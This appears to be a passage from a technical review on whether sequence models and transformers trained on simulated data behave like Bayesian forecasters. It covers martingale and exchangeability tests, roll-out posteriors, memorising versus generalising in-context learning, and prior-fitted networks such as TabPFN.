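A rule can pass all these checks without being exchangeable. Take a moving average that forecasts a 1 with probability 0.5 at first, and then moves a fifth of the way towards each new symbol. From a forecast of g, it moves to 0.8g + 0.2 after a 1 and to 0.8g after a 0. Since a simulated 1 arrives with probability g, the average new forecast is 0.8g + 0.2g = g, so the rule is an exact martingale. But its probabilities depend on order:

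| Sequence | First symbol | Second symbol | Third symbol | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.096 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
| 011 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.104 |

Over three symbols the KL gap is about 0.0004 nats. Reordering can in principle detect a gap this small, but the drift and covariance statistics cannot, because their expected value is exactly zero however many roll-outs one generates.

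*Bayesian predictive inference without a prior* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2021) discusses a family of such rules, including this one, which statisticians call exponential smoothing. Any rule that moves its forecast part of the way towards the newest observation is a martingale, as long as the size of the step doesn't depend on that observation. The coin formula also belongs to the family. Its steps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on give every toss the same weight in the end. With a fixed step of 1/5, older symbols count for less and less.

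The moving average is not stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of a block of observations depends on where the block starts. It gives the pair 11 probability 0.300 in the first two positions and 0.308 in the second and third. As Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) recall in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is stationary and has the martingale property. The copying rule is stationary but lacks the martingale property. Comparing neighbouring pairs at different positions could therefore strengthen the roll-out test.

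### What happens in the limit

The martingale property guarantees exchangeability in the limit. A forecast probability is then a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it converges with probability one, though different roll-outs may converge to different values. Fortini and Petrone note that the observed frequencies in a roll-out converge to the same value as its forecasts, as they do for exchangeable rules, and that the distribution of the remaining sequence approaches an exchangeable one. In their interpretation, a forecaster who uses a non-exchangeable martingale assumes that the process changes over time but eventually stabilises.

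The limit can be very different from the early forecasts. The moving average moves its forecast a fifth of the way toward each new symbol, so the forecast can settle only at 0 or 1. From an empty context, half of its roll-outs end in an unbroken run of ones and half in an unbroken run of zeros. This limit is exchangeable, since it describes a coin that has either two heads or two tails. But the forecast is guaranteed to settle only on data that the rule itself generates. On tosses of a real fair coin, it never settles, and fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

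Trained networks are unlikely to be exact martingales, and several recent papers derive the same kind of limit from weaker conditions. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, Battiston and Cappello (2025) allow the two-step-ahead forecast to differ from the next-step forecast. They require only that the expected sum of these differences over the infinite sequence is finite. Each difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event. Their examples include kernel estimates, which smooth the observed values.

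The majority rule satisfies this condition. Its forecasts drift only when one symbol leads by exactly one, and then by 0.04. Starting from an empty context, this happens 1.25 times on average, because one symbol soon gets more than one ahead and stays there. The expected total drift is therefore 0.05, and the rule becomes exchangeable in the limit, where its forecast settles at either 0.9 or 0.1.

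*Weak convergence of predictive distributions* (2025) studies a related condition, in which forecasts form a quasi-martingale. This requires the absolute values of the expected drifts for each event to have a finite sum. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) let upward and downward drifts cancel, so only the signed sum of the remaining drifts has to vanish. They trained two transformers on simulated coin tosses, and both appeared to meet these signed conditions but failed a quasi-martingale version. However, no finite experiment can confirm a condition on an infinite sequence.

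### Recovering a belief from roll-outs

If a rule is exchangeable, its roll-outs also reveal its implicit posterior. By de Finetti's theorem, continuing a sequence of coin tosses with such a rule is equivalent to drawing θ from the posterior and then tossing a coin with that bias. The share of heads in an infinitely long roll-out therefore equals a random draw of θ. This gives a practical procedure:

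1. Start from the context of interest.
2. Generate a long roll-out.
3. Compute the parameter from the completed sequence, for example as the share of heads.
4. Repeat many times and plot the results, which approximate the implied posterior.

Starting from an empty context gives the implied prior instead.

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, demonstrate the equivalence using a normal distribution with an unknown mean. They drew ten observations from a distribution with mean 2, and an ordinary Bayesian calculation gave a posterior mean of 1.84. They then extended the ten observations with 1,000 simulated ones and recomputed the estimate, repeating this many times. The distribution of these estimates almost exactly matched the posterior.

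Fong and colleagues also apply the procedure to rules that have no explicit prior or likelihood, and call the resulting distribution the martingale posterior. In their view, uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about the observations one has not seen, since a complete population would determine the parameter exactly. The simplest such rule predicts that the next value will repeat one of the observations so far, each equally likely. Simulating from this rule and adding each draw to the pool reproduces an established method called the Bayesian bootstrap. The standard bootstrap draws only from the original pool.

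The test requires that the forecasts converge to some random distribution, and that the average of this limit equals the current forecast. The martingale property ensures both. The majority rule meets only the convergence requirement. After one head, 17 out of 18 roll-outs settle at a forecast of 0.9 for heads and the rest at 0.1. The average of these limits is 0.856, but the rule's current forecast is 0.9.

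Even when a model meets both requirements, the recovered posterior may not be a Bayesian update of the recovered prior. From an empty context, roll-outs of the moving average imply equal chances of a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. By Bayes' rule, a single head should rule out the two-tailed coin, but after one head, only 60 per cent of the roll-outs end in heads. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that without exchangeability, belief updating loses its usual coherence. For a trained model, it is therefore worth recovering both the prior and the posterior and checking whether Bayes' rule connects them.

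In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make this comparison for transformers trained on data simulated from a known prior. They call the procedure predictive Monte Carlo, a term from earlier work by Fortini and Petrone. In a simple coin example, both distributions were close to the correct ones. They argue that comparing forecasts can miss differences between beliefs. For example, someone who is sure that a coin is fair and someone who is sure that it has two identical sides both forecast heads with probability 1/2, but their roll-outs differ from the second toss onwards. This argument applies only to forecasts at a single context, because an exchangeable rule's forecasts at all contexts together determine its prior.

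Every roll-out is finite, and the direction of the resulting error depends on how one computes the parameter. The table shows this for the coin formula after 25 heads in 50 tosses, where the true posterior standard deviation is 0.069.

| Simulated tosses | Standard deviation, simulated tosses only | Standard deviation, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.121 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.056 |
| 450 | 0.073 | 0.065 |

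Using only the simulated tosses overstates the uncertainty, because they include extra sampling noise. Using the whole sequence understates it, because the 50 real tosses are the same in every roll-out. Falck and colleagues use only the simulated samples, while Aswadi and colleagues use the whole sequence. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) extends each dataset to ten times its original size, which corresponds to the last row.

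In regression, a model that predicts only outputs cannot simulate the inputs of future observations. The researcher has to supply them, and the recovered belief can depend on the inputs chosen.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) shows that the quality of the recovered belief depends on how well the model predicts sequences, as measured by log loss. Intuitively, each estimate is a function of a roll-out, so the KL divergence between the true and recovered distributions of estimates cannot exceed the divergence between the corresponding distributions of sequences.

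### Uncertainty that more data would remove

A forecast of 1/2 for heads can come from ignorance about the coin or from certainty that it is fair. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would remove and "aleatoric" for uncertainty that would remain. In the drug trial, enrolling more patients reduces epistemic uncertainty. The company would have to measure something new about each patient, such as a genetic predisposition, to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

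For a coin, the law of total variance gives the split:

variance of next toss = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

On the right, the posterior mean of θ(1 − θ) is the aleatoric part and the posterior variance of θ is the epistemic part. Before any tosses, under the uniform prior, the aleatoric part is 1/6 and the epistemic part is 1/12, for a total of 1/4. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the total is still 1/4, but the epistemic part has fallen to 0.005.

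A single forecast cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but two simulated steps can if the rule is exchangeable, because the covariance between any two future tosses then equals the variance of θ. Under the coin formula, two heads in a row have probability 1/3, and subtracting 1/4, the product of their individual probabilities, gives a variance of 1/12. After n observations the posterior variance is roughly proportional to 1/n, so Falck and colleagues recommend that errors in the covariance statistic be much smaller than 1/n. Without exchangeability, the covariance and the variance can differ widely. The moving average has a covariance of 0.05 between its first two symbols, but its limiting forecast has a variance of 0.25 because it always ends at 0 or 1. Its roll-outs therefore imply that all of its initial uncertainty is epistemic.

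Fortini and colleagues estimate the epistemic part without any roll-outs, from how much the forecast moved as the real data arrived. If Δₖ is the change in the forecast after the k-th observation, their estimate in the standard case is

epistemic variance ≈ (1/n²) Σₖ k² Δₖ²

with the sum running from 1 to n. The coin formula shows why this works. Its k-th change is the difference between the toss and the forecast, divided by k + 2. Multiplying by k roughly cancels the division, so each term is close to the squared forecast error, which averages about θ(1 − θ). The estimate is then about θ(1 − θ)/n, which matches the posterior variance for large n.

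The method needs only one forecast per observation, but it assumes that the changes from one forecast to the next shrink at the right rate. The moving average's changes don't shrink on fair coin tosses. After 200 tosses, the formula would give a variance of about 0.75, which is impossible because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

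## Does training on many simulated datasets make a transformer Bayesian?

Training can move a transformer's forecasts closer to Bayesian ones without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. To study this, researchers choose a prior, simulate many datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict each observation from the ones before it. Because they chose the prior, they can often compute the exact Bayesian forecast and compare it with the transformer's.

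### Why log loss favours Bayesian forecasts

For each training sequence, the simulator draws a task, such as a coin with a particular bias, from the prior and then draws observations from that task. The network receives only the observations.

Consider all the training sequences that begin with the same context c. They come from different tasks, mixed in proportion to the posterior given c, so their next observation follows the posterior predictive distribution p(y | c). If the network forecasts q(y | c), its expected log loss after this context is

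−Σ_y p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ_y p(y | c) log p(y | c) + KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

The first term on the right is the loss of an exact Bayesian forecaster, and the network cannot change it. The second term is zero only if the network's forecast equals the posterior predictive distribution. Feder and Urbanke (2026) use this identity in *Learning Source Structure* to show that the Bayesian forecaster with the training prior, which they call informed Bayes, uniquely minimises the training loss.

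For example, if each coin's probability of heads is drawn from the uniform prior, two thirds of the training sequences that start with a head continue with another head. A network that forecast heads with probability 0.9 after one head would have an average log loss 0.20 nats above the minimum, so training would push its forecast down towards 2/3.

The argument depends on the loss. As Aswadi and colleagues point out, a network trained on squared error learns only the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Tests on such a network cannot show whether the rest of the distribution is right.

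The argument also describes only the minimum of the loss. A trained network behaves like the Bayesian forecaster under four conditions:

- The network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive distribution. Otherwise, training favours the closest forecasts it can represent, which may match a simpler Bayesian model or none.
- The training data contain enough sequences and enough tasks. If the simulator keeps reusing a fixed set of tasks, the loss is lowest for a prior on that set, not for the wider prior from which the tasks came.
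- The optimiser finds the minimum. If it settles elsewhere, the network may follow a different prior, or no prior, at a slightly higher loss.
- The test contexts resemble those in training. The loss weights each context by its probability in training, so it hardly constrains forecasts after very rare contexts.

### How close trained networks come

Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely, and another on coins with a uniformly distributed bias. They tested both on the same sequences from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between exact Bayesian forecasters using the two training distributions as priors was 2.290 bits, which matches the transformers' difference to well within the sampling error of 0.015 bits.

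*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses a similar design for linear regression. The simulator draws a vector of weights from a normal prior, so the exact forecast for any new input is also a normal distribution. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports that experiments of this kind have demonstrated exact Bayesian updating in regression and in hidden Markov models, where an unobserved state drives the sequence. It then examines whether transformers can also infer which kind of model produced the data.

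Some evidence suggests that this training can make a transformer Bayesian. Wakayama and Suzuki, in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), trained a transformer on a mixture of task families and found that its error curve matched that of exact Bayesian inference almost perfectly. Feder and Urbanke mixed three families of sequences over 64 symbols without labelling them. After four symbols, their four-layer networks were within 0.006 bits per symbol of the Bayesian forecaster that weights the three families by their posterior probabilities.

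### When order carries some information

Most of Feder and Urbanke's data come from Markov chains, in which each new symbol depends only on the previous one. A transition matrix gives the probability of each symbol given the previous one. Order matters in such data, so a good predictor will not be exchangeable.

The corresponding condition is Markov exchangeability. A distribution has this property if it gives the same probability to any two sequences that start with the same symbol and contain each transition equally often. One rule with this property applies the coin formula separately to the transitions out of 0 and the transitions out of 1. If the first symbol is 0, the rule gives 0010 and 0100 the same probability, 1/12, because both contain the transitions 00, 01 and 10 once each. It gives 0011 a probability of 1/12 and 0101 a probability of 1/6 because their transitions differ, even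 though both contain the same number of 0s and 1s.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for Markov chains. If every symbol keeps recurring, a distribution is Markov exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains, and the mixing weights act as a prior over transition matrices. A reordering test for such data should therefore use only rearrangements that preserve the first symbol and the transition counts.

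Feder and Urbanke made the problem harder by hiding structure in the chains. In one experiment, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain. The mapping from symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the context. The table below gives the extra loss per symbol after 1,024 symbols, compared with a predictor that knows the true parameters.

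| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040, 0.040 |
| Bayesian model that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.134, 0.143 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian model that treats the 16 symbols as unrelated. One might expect this from a network with too little capacity, but the larger networks also had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

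Another experiment tested whether networks pool information across contexts. All rows of the transition matrix shared a hidden preference for certain symbols, so a Bayesian forecaster could make useful predictions about what follows a symbol it had never seen before. In the hardest setting, a predictor based only on symbol counts did 0.211 bits worse than informed Bayes after such symbols, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse, with a standard error of 0.011.

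### Training on a finite set of tasks

In the experiments described so far, every training sequence came from a newly drawn task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the simulator reuses a fixed set of tasks. They drew M tasks from a normal distribution, each a vector of eight regression weights. They trained transformers on sequences of 16 examples from those tasks only, then tested the networks on both the training tasks and new ones.

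The transformer can be compared with two Bayesian predictors, which *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) calls memorising and generalising. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the M training tasks and achieves the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor uses the full normal distribution as its prior, which in this problem makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights.

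With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the network more like the memorising predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, although the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

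Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the prior in the training data. It is consistent with the definition used here, because ridge regression gives the posterior mean of a Bayesian model with a broader prior. However, these networks were trained on squared error to make point predictions, so the experiment cannot show that their full forecasts would have been Bayesian.

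The network may have stored all the tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorising prior by replacing each task with a small normal distribution, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this blurred predictor. In a smaller network, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks and didn't move when training was four times as long, which is evidence against the explanation that training was too short.

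Increasing the smaller network's width or depth raised its threshold, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the main network's threshold. These results suggest that the implicit prior depends on the network and the optimiser as well as the data.

### Generalising first and memorising later

A network can also switch from one prior to the other during training. Panwar and colleagues reported in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) that a transformer first generalised and then memorised. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this for regression with eight weights in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). With 16 to 128 training tasks, the network's error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised. With 362 or more tasks, the network approached ridge regression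 and stayed there.

That threshold is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found for the same number of weights and examples. Carroll and colleagues used a two-layer network instead of an eight-layer one, and their training setup also differed, so the number of tasks needed may vary between networks.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. In a theory of Bayesian inference over network weights, the cost of a solution after n samples is approximately

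n × (loss per sample) + λ × log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity, roughly its effective number of parameters. The log n term matters most at first, so a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. Suppose that memorising adds 50 to λ and saves 0.01 nats per sample. It then becomes the better solution after about 55,000 samples. If it saves only 0.001 nats, this takes about 670,000. More training tasks make the saving smaller, because the memorising and generalising predictors become more alike, so the switch should come later.

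This is an analogy, since the networks learn by gradient descent rather than by Bayesian inference over weights. In support of it, Carroll and colleagues found that the estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where temporary generalisation began. But the theory implies that networks should always end up memorising, and they could not explain why networks trained on many tasks never did.

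Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the amount of data needed for a switch in a simpler setting. Their training set has D topics, each a probability distribution over K symbols, and N documents of T symbols, each drawn from a single topic. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each symbol, like the coin formula. To specialise, a learner must estimate the D(K − 1) free parameters of the topics. Even a learner that uses the data optimally has an average excess loss of about

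D(K − 1) / (2NT)

nats per symbol over a predictor that knows the topics. With 512 topics, 32 symbols and documents of 128 symbols, this is 62/N, so reaching an excess of 0.01 nats takes about 6,200 documents. The data needed to learn the generalising predictor, by contrast, don't depend on the number of topics. With enough topics it therefore appears first. Cagnetta and Christensen found that trained transformers followed both predictions without any fitted parameters.

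A similar count suggests that a lack of data does not explain the threshold in regression. With 32,768 tasks of eight weights each, the model has about 262,000 task parameters to learn. In their standard runs, Raventós and colleagues trained on 128 million sequences of 16 examples, or nearly 8,000 examples per task parameter. If parameter counting is a fair guide here too, limited capacity or the optimiser is a more likely cause.

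### Recovering the prior as well as the forecasts

These regression studies compared the networks' point predictions with those of the two references. Point predictions can hide even more than full forecasts do, as an example from Aswadi and colleagues shows. Suppose a regression has two weights, and the only observation is an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). Under a normal prior, the posterior is one cluster centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that expects some weights to be near zero, the posterior has the same mean but two clusters, since either weight could account for the output alone. For the new input (1, −1), both posteriors give a mean prediction of 0, but the full forecast has one peak under the normal prior and two under the other.

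Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained transformers to output full distributions and used roll-outs to recover each network's implicit prior and posterior. They did this for sequences of coloured balls drawn from urns, regression and Markov chains.

| | Urns | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden task | 12 colour probabilities | 8 weights | 10 × 10 transition matrix |
| Network parameters | 118,000 | 3.5 million | 100,000 |
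| Training tasks | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
| Observations in context | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Simulated observations | 239 | 56 | 400 |
| Test contexts of each kind | 128 | 50 | 16 |
| Roll-outs per context | 100 | 100 | 128 |

They compared samples from the recovered posteriors with samples from the memorising and generalising ones. Their main measure was the squared energy distance

2E‖U − V‖ − E‖U − U′‖ − E‖V − V′‖

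where U and U′ are independent draws from the recovered distribution, and V and V′ are independent draws from the reference. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A second measure projected the samples onto 100 random directions and compared them along each.

With few training tasks (eight for urns and regression, four for Markov chains), the recovered priors matched the finite training priors. For contexts from the training tasks, the recovered posteriors matched the memorising posteriors, though less closely for Markov chains. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posteriors moved towards the generalising posteriors in all three settings. The temporary generalisation also appeared in all three, with 32 training tasks for urns and regression and eight for Markov chains. These results come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much the thresholds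 vary between runs.

For urns, the roll-outs showed the shift towards generalising, but the forecasts within the 16-ball contexts did not. Aswadi and colleagues note that the network's early forecasts are closer to the memorising predictor. The roll-outs continue to 255 balls, so they also reflect how the network behaves with much longer contexts. The two results may therefore disagree because no single prior fits both the early and late forecasts, rather than because two coherent posteriors differ in a way that the forecasts don't show.

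Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the match is looser for Markov chains because the transition matrix has 90 free parameters and their reference posteriors use a small simplification. Their method of estimating the matrix probably contributes too. A 400-step roll-out visits each of the ten symbols about 40 times, and the method adds one to every transition count. Even with a perfect network, it would therefore estimate a true transition probability of 0.5 as about 21/50, or 0.42.

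### Contexts unlike the training data

In a note called *A Research Question*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár asks what happens when a network is given data that its training prior rules out. In his example, a symbol appears with probability 1/3 in some training sequences and 2/3 in the others, but half the time in the test sequence. The problem would be easier to see if the training coins landed heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely, and the test coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time.

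An exact Bayesian forecaster with the training prior doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin after each head and halves them after each tail. Its forecast probability of heads is a weighted average of 1/3 and 2/3, so it can never exceed 2/3. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, it is 0.665. On the test coin, which lands heads with probability 0.9, a forecast of 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.47 nats per toss, compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9.

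Training has almost no effect on which of these forecasts a network makes, because only about one training sequence in 38 million has at least 90 heads in its first 100 tosses. Forecasting 0.9 instead of 2/3 after every such start would raise the network's expected training loss on the next toss by about 0.000000005 nats.

Exactly Bayesian rules can also produce both forecasts. Suppose a network's implicit prior puts a weight of 0.0001 on the uniform distribution and splits the rest between the two training coins. The uniform part adds at most about 0.0001 nats to the loss over an entire training sequence. But after 90 heads in 100 tosses, it has 98 per cent of the posterior weight, and the forecast is 0.89. So two networks could both be exactly exchangeable and perform almost equally well on the training data, yet make very different forecasts for an unfamiliar coin.

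In Huszár's example, an equal mixture of the two training sources would give the ideal forecast of 1/2, but a Bayesian forecaster keeps the mixture equal only while the two symbols have appeared equally often. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which puts the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favor of one training coin over the other. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) makes a related point about choosing a context to steer a Bayesian predictor. Under many priors, including the uniform one, the posterior narrows to a single value as data accumulate, so no long context can keep it split between two coins.

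Experiments on unfamiliar data have given mixed results. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a fixed pair of values, and each value in the pair followed its own Markov chain. They then scrambled the symbols, so the two chains were no longer independent. Informed Bayes can still only fit two separate chains, so in one setting it keeps losing about 2.24 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. The transformer made the same mistake. After 1,024 symbols, its measured loss was 2.309 bits above that of a predictor with the true parameters, compared with 2.299 for informed Bayes.

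In another test, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both transition matrices after 256 symbols. Informed Bayes assumes the matrices never change, so replacing them adds to its loss, and replacing both should add exactly twice as much as replacing one. At the end of the sequence, the predicted extra loss for replacing both was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350 bits. As they note, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the close match between the predicted and measured losses is better evidence of Bayesian behaviour.

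Aswadi and colleagues found less agreement in regression. With eight training tasks and a context from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising one. The network may follow some other posterior, or its forecasts may be too inconsistent for roll-outs to recover any posterior. Reordering the observations could show whether exchangeability fails here, but roll-outs can remain valid under weaker conditions, so this test would not settle which explanation is right.

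### Choosing actions instead of predicting observations

The log-loss argument also applies to networks that learn to act. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward from it. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) takes a list of past choices and rewards as input and learns to predict which arm is best. With ideal training, the probability it gives each arm would equal the posterior probability that the arm is best. Choosing arms with these probabilities is a Bayesian strategy called Thompson sampling.

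Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks behave this way. In their main bandit problems, a Bayesian agent needs only the number of times it chose each arm and the arm's total reward. They therefore changed the contexts while keeping both quantities fixed, either by sorting the entries by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with new ones that had the same sum. Across 5,000 contexts per test, DPT's average action probabilities changed in every setting. The largest p-value was 0.0002, meaning that an average change at least that large would have a 0.02% chance of occurring if the true average were zero.

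These tests show that the changes are real, but a p-value doesn't measure their size. The altered contexts also differ from the training data. In training, rewards almost never rise steadily over hundreds of choices. The replacement rewards had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the original rewards. An exact Bayesian agent would ignore both changes, so DPT is not Bayesian on every context, but it could still be close to Bayesian on ordinary ones. Random shuffles would give more typical contexts, but Chen and colleagues could not use them because their test averages signed differences, which random shuffling cancels out. Measuring the variance across orderings would avoid this problem.

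They also trained a version of DPT that ignores the order of its context by design. Sorting then had no effect, but the network still failed the reward-replacement tests.

DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do and tested them for the martingale property. One variant, DPT′, failed every test, but even a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail because it learns to predict the reward of the best arm. That reward is higher on average than the reward a Bayesian agent expects from an arm that may not be the best. With no data and five arms whose mean rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected reward is 5/6 for the best arm and 1/2 for any given arm. The difference shrinks as the agent learns about the arms, but it biases the simulated rewards upwards.

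The other variant, GDPT, provides better evidence because it learns to predict the next choice and reward in sequences produced by Thompson sampling. It passed only two of the martingale tests, both among the 15 that used yes-or-no rewards and contexts GDPT had collected itself. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling despite failing the tests, so good decisions are not enough to show that a network samples from a posterior.

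## Do prior-fitted networks update consistently as data are added?

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a transformer trained on datasets simulated from a chosen prior, so that it can forecast the labels of a new dataset without further training. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. It is now best known for its use on tables, where each row is an observation with several features and a label. Training on log loss moves each forecast towards the posterior predictive distribution, but training is never perfect, and small errors can make forecasts at different context sizes inconsistent with one another.

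### An architecture that ignores row order

A transformer processes a row by mixing in a weighted average of information from other rows, an operation called attention. In Müller and colleagues' design, the labelled rows of the context attend to one another, and each test row attends only to the context. They also left out positional encodings, which normally mark the order of a transformer's inputs. Shuffling the context therefore doesn't change any forecast, and neither does adding or removing other test rows.

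This does not make the joint distribution exchangeable. Take a context C and two more rows, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Exchangeability requires

q(y₁ | x₁, C) · q(y₂ | x₂, C, x₁, y₁) = q(y₂ | x₂, C) · q(y₁ | x₁, C, x₂, y₂)

These four forecasts come from three different contexts, each requiring a separate pass through the network. The architecture guarantees only that the order of rows within a context doesn't affect the forecasts. The training loss scores each forecast separately and has no term penalising a difference between the two sides.

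Forecasting both test rows in a single pass doesn't help, because the network gives a separate distribution for each. Multiplying the two distributions would treat the labels as independent. For two tosses of a coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads, this would give two heads a probability of 1/4 instead of the correct 1/3.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) analyses a simplified network with one attention layer, in which the test row takes weighted averages over the context rows. Duplicating every context row leaves these averages unchanged, so on coin tosses the forecast depends on the share of heads but not on the number of tosses. Suppose the network forecasts heads with probability 0.7 after one head, and 0.5 after one head and one tail. It must also forecast 0.7 after two heads. Starting from one head, it therefore gives heads then tails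 a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but tails then heads only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. No setting of the weights can reproduce the coin formula, which rises from 2/3 to 3/4 with the second head. A designer can remove this particular limitation by letting the test row attend to itself as well, since its share of the attention then depends on the size of the context.

### Comparisons with exact posteriors

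The first PFNs came very close to exact Bayesian forecasts. Müller and colleagues trained them on functions drawn from a Gaussian process, for which the exact forecast has a formula. In the plotted examples, the networks' means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Their log loss was close to the optimum on datasets of up to 2,000 points, and came closer with more training. When the settings of the Gaussian process were unknown, the exact forecast had no formula. In that case, the network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations and ran over 200 times faster than either.

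A small excess loss limits how much symmetrising could improve such a network on data like those in training, but the excess adds up across forecasts. With an excess of 0.001 nats per forecast, symmetrising could reduce the total loss over 100 rows by up to 0.1 nats.

Researchers have no exact posterior to compare with the predictions of current tabular models. The prior of TabPFN, the most prominent PFN, is a distribution over structural causal models. Each is a random graph of computations with noise at every node, and the simulator takes the features and the label from randomly chosen nodes. TabICL, another tabular model, uses a similar prior. Some later versions of TabPFN were further trained on real datasets, so their training distribution is no longer purely a simulated prior.

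### Why an exact Bayesian forecast can drift

A perfectly trained PFN may fail a martingale check. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trace this to the prior. They call a prior separable if the feature distribution is independent of the rule linking features to labels. Under a non-separable prior, the features of a test row are evidence about which task produced the data, and a network trained on log loss learns to use that evidence. They prove that even simple causal priors can be non-separable. A mixture of two kinds of simulator is also non-separable if the simulators differ in both their features and their labelling rules.

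For example, suppose a simulator picks one of two tasks with equal probability. In task A, a row's feature is + with probability 0.8, and its label is 1 with probability 0.9 regardless of the feature. In task B, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. With no context, the exact probability that a + row has label 1 is 0.74, because the + makes task A four times as likely as task B.

A researcher now adds a second + row to the context, draws its label from the forecast, and recomputes the first row's forecast, which averages 0.82. The forecaster treats the second + as further evidence for task A, even though the researcher chose it. If the researcher adds a − row instead, the average forecast falls to 0.35.

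Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift of this kind in exact forecasts, computed without a trained network, under a prior with clustered features. They used 2,000 contexts of two rows each. For typical test rows, the effect fades as the context grows and identifies the task. The team doesn't yet know how much it matters for the large tabular models.

Non-separability also complicates the reordering test, because even an exactly Bayesian forecaster's product of label forecasts can depend on the order of the rows. In the two-task example, the exact forecaster's probabilities of label 1 for a + row and a − row multiply to 0.74 × 0.82 = 0.61 if the + row comes first, but 0.26 × 0.82 = 0.21 if the − row does. The forecaster's distribution over whole rows is exchangeable, and the order matters only because the product leaves out the probabilities of the features. For these two rows, the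 version of the KL gap that Mortimer and colleagues define for regression is 0.098 nats instead of zero.

No published study appears to have measured the KL gap of a prior-fitted network. The obvious first test would be on a network trained on a separable prior, such as one of the Gaussian-process networks, because the exact forecasts have a gap of zero, so any gap must come from the network. Computing time isn't a serious obstacle. A 500-step roll-out from TabPFN with binary labels takes about 70 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, scoring 40 rows in 256 orders would take about 24 minutes per dataset.

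### Roll-outs from TabPFN

The evidence that TabPFN lacks the martingale property is weaker than some of the literature suggests. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, cite the absence of this property as a reason not to generate roll-outs from a PFN. Their revised paper reports no drift measurements for TabPFN, however, and the results they rely on, from Falck and colleagues, come from tests of language models.

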